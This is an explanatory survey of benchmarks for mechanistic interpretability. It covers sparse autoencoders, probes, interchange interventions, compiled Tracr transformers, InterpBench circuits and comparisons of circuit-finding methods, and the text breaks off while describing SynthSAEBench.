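# Benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability: known algorithms, data with latent structure, and natural tasks

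## Ground truth in interpretability benchmarks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A neural network is a program that runs on a large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. Engineers design the training process but not the procedure that the finished weights carry out, and in most cases they do not know what that procedure is. Researchers hope that studying the internal mechanisms will let them predict and control AI systems better than they can by watching outputs alone.

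A benchmark for mechanistic interpretability tests the tools researchers use to study models. Its makers pick a case where they already know something about the right answer, run a tool on it, and score the result against what they know. This prior knowledge, called the ground truth, is scarce because nobody has a complete and correct description of the inside of an ordinary language model. Intuition about how a network solves a task is a poor substitute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might do such sums by adding and carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

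### What the methods produce

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Interpretability methods work on these activations and on the connections between layers.

Many of them look for features. A feature is a variable that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French, often as a direction in the activations: the further the activations point that way, the more strongly the feature is present. A layer of 100 numbers has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more if the directions may overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is superposition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as

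x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the vector of activations, each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input, which is zero for most features most of the time. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of dimensions.

Superposition works only while few features are active at once. For example, a layer can represent three features in two dimensions by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the activations are (2, 0), and anyone who knows the directions can tell which feature is active. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel to (0, 0), which is also what the layer produces when none is active.

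A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for undoing superposition. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. Its encoder turns x into a long list z that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds x from z as a weighted sum of learned directions. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand term is the error of the reconstruction, the right-hand term is a charge on the total activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is one SAE unit, and the hope is that each unit matches one feature. An ideal SAE for the example in the plane would have three units, one for each direction. Real ones are far larger: for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 units, 32 times the number of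 dimensions. Nothing in the formula guarantees the match between units and features. Christopher Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, points out that the charge on z can be the same whether one unit carries a concept or several units share it.

To use a linear probe, a researcher first names a variable and then trains a linear model to predict it from the activations. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a tiny network that shows why a probe's success is weak evidence that the network uses the variable. The network takes three digits i, j and k and has three hidden units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output is a copy of the middle unit. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, although that unit has no effect on the output.

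Researchers can show this by ablating a component, which means replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. The network still adds correctly when the i + j unit is set to zero, but it always outputs zero when the middle unit is set to zero. The middle unit and its connections are this network's circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out the task. The faithfulness of a proposed circuit is how well it reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated, and this circuit reproduces it exactly.

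In an interchange intervention, which is a more selective experiment, the researcher runs a model on one input while setting a chosen component to the value it takes on another. Sharkey and colleagues describe running a language model on "the capital of France is" with an activation recorded on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the component carries information that differs between the two prompts. The swap can't show whether the component also carries information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

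Such swaps let researchers test a more ambitious kind of answer, one that matches the variables of an algorithm to places in the network, such as "this layer holds the running total." They make the same swap in both the algorithm and the network, then compare the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two results agree.

### Why a plausible answer needs a test

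Most of these methods return something even when there is nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They scored the SAEs with a common procedure in which a language model describes the text that activates a unit, then uses that description to tell words correctly marked as activating the unit from words marked wrongly. Across models of 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, SAEs trained on the random networks often scored about as well as those trained on the trained networks, though the gap was wider in small models. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, which suggests that the SAEs had found real patterns in the random networks. These were mostly units that respond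 to one word or a few words. Heap and colleagues suspect that the patterns were already in the text and survived being passed through random weights.

A description of a network's activations can be accurate without being evidence of anything the network learned. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which capture their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Suppose a layer's activations vary with colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle). An SAE might return a unit for "red square", or separate units for "red" and "square", and that layer's activations alone are not enough to determine which division later layers use. Some commenters thought this less damaging than the title suggests, because interventions can show whether a feature affects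 the output, and because it would already be valuable to know which human concepts are present, however the network divides them up.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of brain locations tested, reported regions that responded to human emotion. The paper describes a similar result in a language model with random weights, where a simple probe could still predict better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A random network provides a limited form of ground truth, because the researcher knows that it has learned nothing from training. This is a weak test, as the paper concedes, because a method that finds nothing in a random network may still give a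 false account of a trained one.

Interventions are better evidence than correlations, but they can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that replacing part of a layer's activations can change behaviour as a hypothesis predicts, but through a different pathway from the one the hypothesis describes.

### Where the known answer can sit

An interpretability result comes out of four steps: some process generates data, training on the data produces a network, the network produces activations when it runs, and a method turns those activations into an explanation. A benchmark can define its ground truth at different steps, and the choice determines what a score means.

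Benchmark makers can set a network's computation directly, by writing the weights by hand or compiling a program into them. They can also train a network towards a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a method for this, interchange intervention training, which pushes the network to respond to swaps of its internal activations as the algorithm would. In these cases the makers know the mechanism, but the network may look unlike anything ordinary training produces.

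Researchers can also construct activations directly, without a network. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and added up about 20 of them, at varying strengths, to make each sample. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the samples. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four types captured about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active units per input, recovered 43%. This gap between variance captured and features recovered could be measured only because all the true features were known. However, the method relies on the assumption that real activations are sums of this kind, and without a network it can't test whether an SAE helps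 explain a computation.

The known answer can also be the latent variables of the process that generated the data, which are hidden quantities that shape the data without appearing in them. Geiger and colleagues used artificial sentence pairs, full of phrases such as "every baker" and "not every book". An algorithm had worked out whether one sentence in each pair implies or contradicts the other, moving along a tree from words to phrases to whole sentences. A network based on the language model BERT reached 88% accuracy on new pairs, and interchange interventions showed that it had partly reproduced the tree. An LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same data, reached 46% and showed no such structure. Because the LSTM also failed at the task, the comparison doesn't show whether a network could succeed without the tree.

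Researchers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, to show a particular behaviour, such as giving a wrong answer whenever a certain word appears in the question. They then know what the model does and what caused the behaviour, but not which components produce it.

For a natural task in an ordinary language model, researchers may have only a hypothesis about how the model performs it. For example, earlier researchers proposed a circuit for how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A benchmark can compare a method's answer against this proposed circuit, which then serves as the reference circuit. But the reference circuit came from the same kind of analysis that the benchmark is testing, so a low score may mean that either the method or the reference circuit is wrong.

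Across all these types of benchmark, there is a tradeoff between realism and certainty about the ground truth. Benchmark designers who train a network in the usual way cannot be sure which algorithm it learned. If they force the network to implement a known algorithm, interpretability methods may behave differently on it than on normally trained networks.

### Two networks that add three numbers

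Even in simple addition, it is possible to know the data without knowing the mechanism. Two networks, A and B, could each add three digits x, y and z using two hidden units. Network A stores x + y in one unit and z in the other, while network B stores y + z in one unit and x in the other. Each outputs the sum of its two units, so A computes (x + y) + z and B computes x + (y + z).

The same training data could produce either network, and no behavioural test can distinguish them, because their outputs agree on every possible input. Someone who knows that every label is x + y + z still does not know whether the network ever computes x + y. Suppose a benchmark's makers generated the labels by adding x and y first, and so put x + y in the answer key. They would mark down a method that correctly found y + z in network B.

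An interchange intervention can tell the two apart, if the researcher chooses the inputs with care. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the technique with a network that adds three numbers. They run it on (1, 2, 3) but insert the intermediate sum from (4, 5, 6). If the network works like A, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. As it happens, network B also gives 12 when its own intermediate sum is swapped, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Other pairs separate them:

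| Input | Input that supplies the intermediate sum | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 5, 6) | 12 + 3 = 15 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

If the inserted sum comes from (x′, y′, z′), network A gives x′ + y′ + z and network B gives x + y′ + z′. These are equal whenever x and z change by the same amount, which happens for 6.7% of random pairs of inputs with digits from 0 to 9. A researcher who mistook B's sum for x + y would therefore score 6.7% over all pairs, but could score 100% if the sample happened to contain only pairs where the two outputs are equal. So Geiger and colleagues require agreement on every pair before they call the algorithm a correct description of the network.

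A linear probe can do worse. If both networks have three extra units that copy x, y and z but feed into nothing, the probe can read x + y and y + z perfectly from either network, because each is a sum of values in the activations.

Networks trained on the task are messier than A or B. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then tested at each layer whether the model held X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z as an intermediate sum. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the full total was left. In between, X + Y fitted best, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to Z yet when it processes Y. But even X + Y fitted only partly, and they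 concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs. The hypothesis that a layer holds whatever is needed for the full sum scored perfectly at every layer, because almost no result could contradict it. An accuracy score therefore means little unless we know how much the hypothesis could have got wrong.

### The microprocessor experiment

Neuroscience has a well-known precedent for testing methods on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of the MOS 6502 as if it were a brain. This chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They treated its 3,510 transistors as neurons and the start-up of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviour. Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how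 to study the brain*, that they chose the chip because "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

Several of Jonas and Kording's analyses resemble interpretability methods. They disabled each transistor in turn, much as one would ablate a unit. In 1,560 cases no game could draw its first frame, and in 1,565 cases there was no effect. In 186 cases exactly one game failed, because the transistor carried out a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that only that game happened to need at start-up. It would therefore be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. When they reduced the activity of the whole chip to six components, some of these matched its clock and the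 signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct but gave little idea of how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is not a brain, but they argue that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to study, since it has one kind of transistor, no randomness, and a complete wiring diagram. They attribute part of the failure to the choice of behaviour, because starting a game involves many operations at once. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The results of ablation in neural networks also depend on the task the researcher picks.

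Jonas and Kording called for researchers to test their methods on complex artificial systems with known workings before trusting them on brains. They named artificial neural networks as another engineered system that nobody yet understood. Sharkey and colleagues now call for the same practice within interpretability, with compiled programs and interchange intervention training as ways to obtain networks whose workings are known. Potts recounts an argument against organising the field around benchmarks, made by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of the AI company Anthropic, that a young field needs room to explore without fixed measures of success. Potts shares the worry that benchmarks encourage small improvements to old ideas, but thinks it is worse to go without them, because attention then goes to whatever is fashionable and to groups that are already famous. In Potts's experience, new benchmarks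 are also quick and inexpensive to make. AxBench, which compares ways of steering language models, took a few months and a small budget.

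## Transformers built to contain a known circuit: Tracr and InterpBench

The surest way to know how a network works is to write its weights yourself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made this practical with a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because compiled transformers look very different from trained ones, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to follow compiled programs. The 86 networks in their collection, *InterpBench*, have weights that look like those of ordinary trained transformers, but we know their circuits with less certainty.

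### Compiling a small program

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or characters, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. These lists make up the residual stream, a shared memory that every component reads from and adds its result to. An attention head moves information between tokens by taking a weighted average of values from different positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes new values for each token from that token's own list.

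In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to these components. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position, as an MLP can. A "select" instruction compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. For each position, an "aggregate" instruction then averages a variable over the positions paired with it. Together, select and aggregate correspond to an attention head.

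Lindner and colleagues use a program called frac_prevs as their main example. At each position it computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 where the token is x and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages is_x over the marked positions.

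On the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions marked | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation. It then works out every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are both limited. Next it translates each elementwise operation into an MLP, which often works as a lookup table, and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head. Finally, it assigns these components to layers, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of all other variables, and writes out the weights.

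The compiled frac_prevs model keeps 14 numbers for each token. Twelve hold the token's identity, its position, and a constant 1 that other components can use. The other two are slots for is_x and frac_prevs, and start at zero. The model has four layers, because attention and MLP layers must alternate and attention must come first. The first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP looks up whether the token is x and writes the result to the is_x slot. The second attention layer computes the fraction and writes it to the frac_prevs slot, and the last MLP does nothing.

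The attention layer has to turn a yes-or-no selection into an average. Attention heads give each position a score, then convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with far more weight on higher scores. The compiler gives marked positions a score of 100 and unmarked ones a score of 0, so at the letter c, the three marked positions each get almost exactly a third of the weight. The head averages their is_x values, 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3.

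Because the compiler placed every variable, a researcher can look up where each one is stored and which component wrote it. If an interpretability method identifies the first attention layer as important for frac_prevs, the method is wrong.

### Why a compiled network is a poor stand-in for a trained one

Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, and none of its features are in superposition. Each variable has its own coordinates in the activations, so a method could find the variables by reading the activations one number at a time, an approach that would fail on a trained network. RASP also restricts what a compiled network can compute. Its programs map a sequence to a definite output, whereas language models produce probabilities, and many of their components only make some words slightly more or less likely.

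Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions, kept all the other weights fixed, and penalised any change to the output of each layer. For frac_prevs, 6 dimensions worked about as well as the original 14. When they compressed to 8, the model represented the important variables in mostly separate dimensions and dropped the letters a, b and c, which the task doesn't need. The position variables overlapped, which makes this an example of superposition in a network whose features are all known.

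The same procedure did not fully preserve the computation of a program that sorts numbers. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the compiled model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed around 0.8. The compiled model stores each number's target position using separate slots, one per position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single quantity. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the program was no longer an exact description of the network, even though they had trained only one matrix and used a training objective that explicitly favored preserving the computation.

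Compiled models were also scarce, because RASP is awkward to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried to get language models to write the programs. They checked that each program ran and gave the right output on 1,000 test inputs, both before and after compilation. GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded on 57 of 101 tasks (56%) with five attempts at each, compared with 96% in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs themselves and released 121 in total. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP functions.

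They recommend these models for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. They think a method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so a failure on compiled models would count against it. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar", but they are less sure that failure counts against a method, since it might depend on some property that trained networks have and compiled ones lack.

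The programs may be more realistic than the weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction. They rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to remove unneeded parts. When a network had learned a method that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, they often recovered a short, readable program. Because the networks were small and the tasks algorithmic, the result is little evidence of how language models process ordinary text.

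### Training a network to follow the program

InterpBench starts from interchange intervention training. The designer first decides which component of the network should hold each of the algorithm's variables. Training then minimises

L(swap) = Σ Loss( A(b, V ← s), N(b, C ← s) )

where A is the algorithm, N is the network, V is one of the algorithm's variables, and C is the component that should hold V. The sum runs over pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s. A(b, V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when V takes the value it would have on s, and N(b, C ← s) is the network's output after the matching swap. The loss is zero when the two always agree.

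The formula has a loophole, because it only ever swaps components that belong to the circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three units, only one of which is in the circuit. Suppose the circuit's unit holds 3x, the other two hold x and −x, and the network outputs the sum of all three plus 2. With 1 as the base input and 4 as the source, swaps give these results:

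| Unit swapped | Network's output | Output it should give |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| 3x (in the circuit) | 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14 | 14 |
| x (outside the circuit) | 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 | 5 |

The network's output is always correct, and swapping the circuit's unit has exactly the intended effect, so L(swap) is zero. But the other two units also affect the output, and their effects cancel out only if no one intervenes on them. An interpretability method could reasonably include these units in the circuit, but the benchmark would count that as an error.

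Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with a second term, which they call the strictness loss:

L(strict) = Σ Loss( y, N(b, U ← s) )

Here U is a component outside the circuit and y is the correct output for the base input. This term penalises any change in the output when U takes its value from another input. In the example, with squared error as the loss, swapping the x unit gives a loss of (8 − 5)² = 9. The network can avoid the penalty only if the units outside the circuit don't affect its output. A third term rewards the correct output when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues call the combination strict interchange intervention training.

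Gupta and colleagues applied the method to 85 RASP programs, 59 from TracrBench and 26 written by GPT-4. The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are not part of the circuit. Each head in the compiled model was matched to a random head in the same layer of the new one. The 86th model has a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers proposed for sentences like the one about Mary and John. One part finds the repeated name, another passes on its position, and a third makes every name except the repeated one more likely.

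For their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models trained on RASP programs. One computes frac_prevs, and others remove repeated tokens or detect words typical of spam. Gupta and colleagues trained each model until it passed every swap test, both inside and outside the circuit, on held-out inputs. Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

### Checking that the circuit is there

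Gupta and colleagues then swapped each component in turn and counted how often the output changed. In most of the 16 models, swapping a component of the circuit changed every output. Swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. The highest rate was 9%, in the frac_prevs model, and the next highest was 4%. In networks trained without the strictness loss, many components outside the circuit clearly affected the output.

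For comparison, the InterpBench paper ran the same test on GPT-2 small, using the circuit researchers had proposed for the sentences about Mary and John. Swapping a component inside that circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some outside components had more effect than some inside ones. These averages leave out the first MLP. Swapping it changed the output almost every time, but the proposed circuit doesn't include it because the researchers hadn't studied it. By this standard, InterpBench's known circuits are separated from the rest of the model far more clearly than one that researchers have worked out from a trained model.

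The result also held when Gupta and colleagues replaced each component's activation with its average. It did not hold when they set activations to zero (zero ablation). In about half of the 16 models, components outside the circuit then affected the output. In a model that compares the numbers of open and closed brackets, zeroing a typical outside component changed 75% of the outputs. In the spam detector, zeroing one of the outside components changed 10% of the outputs, while zeroing the circuit changed none.

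At least some of this can be explained without assuming that the circuits are wrong. The strictness loss penalizes components whose effect varies with the input, but not those that always contribute the same amount. Suppose a network computes 3x + 2 as 3x + 5 − 3, where the 5 comes from a unit outside the circuit. The unit holds 5 on every input, so swapping in its value from another input, or its average, changes nothing, but setting it to zero changes the output to 3x − 3. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the components outside the circuit that had large effects under zero ablation varied very little, though a few did not fit this pattern. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable because it can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

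A tougher test is to replace everything outside the circuit at once, which is how researchers usually measure faithfulness. When averages were used as replacements, accuracy on the 14 tasks with categories as answers ranged from 63% to 100%. For the frac_prevs model, which outputs a number, none of the outputs were within 0.05 of the right value. About 84% were within 0.25, a wide margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. So a method could find exactly the known circuit and still get a poor faithfulness score. One likely reason is that training for these 16 models swapped only one outside component at a time.

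### How realistic the networks are

Gupta and colleagues also trained transformers on the same tasks in the usual way, to see whether the InterpBench networks resemble ordinary ones. For the frac_prevs task, they compared the networks' weights using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence from the ordinary network was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the InterpBench model.

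The InterpBench paper also compared the networks using Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a circuit-finding method. The test was to remove the components that ACDC rejected at a range of cut-offs and record how accuracy fell. Averaged over five tasks, the results for ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for InterpBench models and 0.57 with those for compiled models. The circuits were also harder for ACDC to recover in InterpBench models than in compiled ones.

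These tests show that the networks resemble other tiny transformers trained on the same small tasks, but not that they resemble language models. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that InterpBench models lack the normalisation layers that a typical transformer uses to rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. Without these layers, the link between one component's output and another's input is exactly linear, which makes the networks easier to analyse.

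### Comparing five ways to find a circuit

Circuit-finding methods treat a network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and try to pick out the edges that matter for a task. Gupta and colleagues compared five:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, testing edges one at a time by intervention and removing those that make little difference.
- Node-level subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping too many.
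- Edge-level subnetwork probing does the same for individual connections.
- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of changing every edge at once, from the network's gradients, without carrying out each change.
- Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several points between the original activation and its replacement.

All five methods can be set to keep more or fewer edges, so comparing them at one setting would be unfair. AUROC avoids this by scoring how a method ranks the edges. Suppose a network has two edges in the circuit and three outside it, and a method gives the circuit edges scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and the others 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The circuit edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a circuit edge and an outside edge, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

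ACDC performed better than the other methods, though its lead over some of them was small. The table compares it with each method across the 16 models. The last column estimates the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no advantage.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
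| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The result for node-level probing was new, since ACDC's developers had found no clear winner when they compared the two methods on a handful of tasks, mostly with reference circuits that people had worked out by hand. But part of the gap may come from the scoring. Node-level probing doesn't choose edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as chosen whenever the method kept the components at both ends. This can add false edges between components that are in the circuit.

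Gupta and colleagues also describe ACDC as substantially better than edge-level probing, but 0.541 is barely above even odds and below their own threshold for a small effect. Their claim that integrated gradients are "as good as ACDC" is also too strong, because the lack of a significant difference across 16 models is weak evidence that there is none.

### Does the ranking reflect the methods or the benchmark?

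Plain attribution patching did badly, but this may be partly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every test. Such small gradients matter for any method that uses gradients to predict the effect of a change.

For example, suppose the output is the logistic function of an activation. This function is an S-shaped curve, almost flat where the output is near 0 or 1 and steep in between. If the activation is 10, the output is almost exactly 1 and the slope is about 0.00005. A method that relies on this slope would predict that changing the activation to −10 lowers the output by about 0.001, but the output actually falls from almost 1 to almost 0. Averaging the slope over the path from 10 to −10 gives the right answer, which would explain why integrated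 gradients did so much better. ACDC avoids the problem by making the change and measuring the result. Plain attribution patching has known weaknesses in other networks too, but we can't tell from InterpBench how much of its low score comes from those and how much from this unusual style of training.

The circuits are also simpler than the number of models suggests. When Gupta and colleagues ablated components one at a time, eight of the 16 main models gave a single value across all the components in the circuit, which suggests that the circuit has only one. The tasks fit this reading, since they include checking whether each word has an odd or even number of letters and alternating capital and small letters within words. A program can do these one token at a time, and Tracr turns such a program into a single MLP that works as a lookup table. Finding one MLP is much easier than tracing information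 through several layers.

The full InterpBench collection also contains many duplicate circuits. Tan and colleagues examined the 84 models that come from RASP programs and are not versions of the indirect object identification task. They excluded one because the released model was defective and 48 because their circuits were identical to those of eight others, which left 35. Different tasks can have the same circuit. For example, squaring a number, cubing it and taking its cosine can all use the same MLP.

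Making more models of this kind is not easy either. Tan and colleagues tried the training procedure on 30 more programs from TracrBench, and 21 of the resulting networks did not reproduce the original program's behaviour. Another program took too long to compile, so they kept only eight models.

Tan and colleagues used the enlarged set to test two new methods. One trains a separate network on models with known circuits and uses it to predict the circuits of unseen models. They did not split models with matching programs or circuits between training and testing. This method reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 held-out models. The other method, which fits each model separately and doesn't need known circuits, reached 0.950. Scores this high make it hard to distinguish good methods from better ones. A method trained on known circuits might also learn patterns that are specific to this training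 procedure and absent from other networks, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this type.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that makes no interventions. It records a model's activations and uses linear regression to find which components predict which later ones. On the 16 main InterpBench models, it was about as accurate as attribution patching with integrated gradients and took much less computing time. However, regression may be easier on these models than on an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues say that the strictness loss tends to make components outside the circuit constant across inputs, and a constant component can't predict anything. In an ordinary network, components that are irrelevant to one task still vary because the network uses them for others. The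 result may therefore not show that interventions are less necessary than researchers had thought.

### Putting several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench model does one task, while a language model does many with the same components. With so few features to store, the InterpBench models have little need for superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *MIB* (2025), a benchmark based mainly on pretrained models that also includes one InterpBench-type network, likewise describes InterpBench's tasks as relatively simple. One way to get a richer network is to start with a pretrained language model and train it, layer by layer, to reproduce the activations of a compiled program, as *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes. The model then contains a known algorithm alongside everything else it has learned.

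Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, instead combined several small circuits in one new network. They designed four algorithms by hand. One checks whether a string of brackets balances, another checks whether it has more opening than closing brackets, and two remove repeated letters in different ways. The circuits use separate attention heads but share MLPs. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped sharing MLPs would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as many neurons in language models do.

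Combining tasks made the swaps harder to define. Each input begins with a token that specifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. If a swap changes this token from "letters" to "brackets", the network has to do the bracket task on a string of letters, for which the algorithm's output is undefined. Anders and Garriga-Alonso avoided this problem by replacing each letter with a random bracket before running the algorithm.

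They also changed the training procedure. The original strictness loss swaps one component outside the circuit at a time, and they suspected that it could miss redundant components. For instance, if two heads outside the circuit compute the same useful information, one is always intact when the other is swapped. In the new version, each component outside the circuit has a 50% chance of being included in every swap. They also combined the three loss terms into one instead of updating the weights separately for each, which made training more stable. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 models they added to InterpBench after their main evaluation.

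Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the InterpBench models that were public at the time and judged that some tasks did not work as intended and that others were "pure memorization". They considered five tasks the most robust, including frac_prevs and the removal of repeated tokens. None of these five is among the eight whose circuits seem to consist of a single component.

The project ended before they could check whether the shared MLPs contained polysemantic neurons, or train any SAEs on them. They also did not know how they would interpret an SAE's failure to find the expected features, since the SAE might be flawed or training might not have produced the intended circuit.

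## Synthetic activations with known features: SynthSAEBench

When researchers build activations from features they have chosen, they know that the features are there for an SAE to find. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds activations from 16,384 features. Unlike the features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, which were active independently of each other, these are correlated, and many belong to a hierarchy. The benchmark includes correlation and hierarchy because earlier work had found that SAEs struggle with both.

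Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs rest on the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions, which is true of this data by construction. They argue that a type of SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model.

### Earlier toy models

Earlier research on artificial features mostly used very few of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. One network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90%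 of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

This showed directly that superposition can arise from ordinary training, although Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later papers on SAEs each used their own handful of constructed features to study one problem at a time, which made their results hard to compare.

### How the benchmark makes an activation

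Every activation in SynthSAEBench follows the earlier formula for superposition, with a constant offset b, called the bias, added:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ + b

Here a is the vector of activations, each d is a feature's direction and each c is that feature's strength. All the structure is in the strengths; the directions are random vectors of length 1, which the program adjusts slightly to reduce their overlap.

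The program gives each feature a random score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A feature with firing probability p fires if its score falls in the top fraction p of that distribution. For p = 0.1, the score must exceed 1.28.

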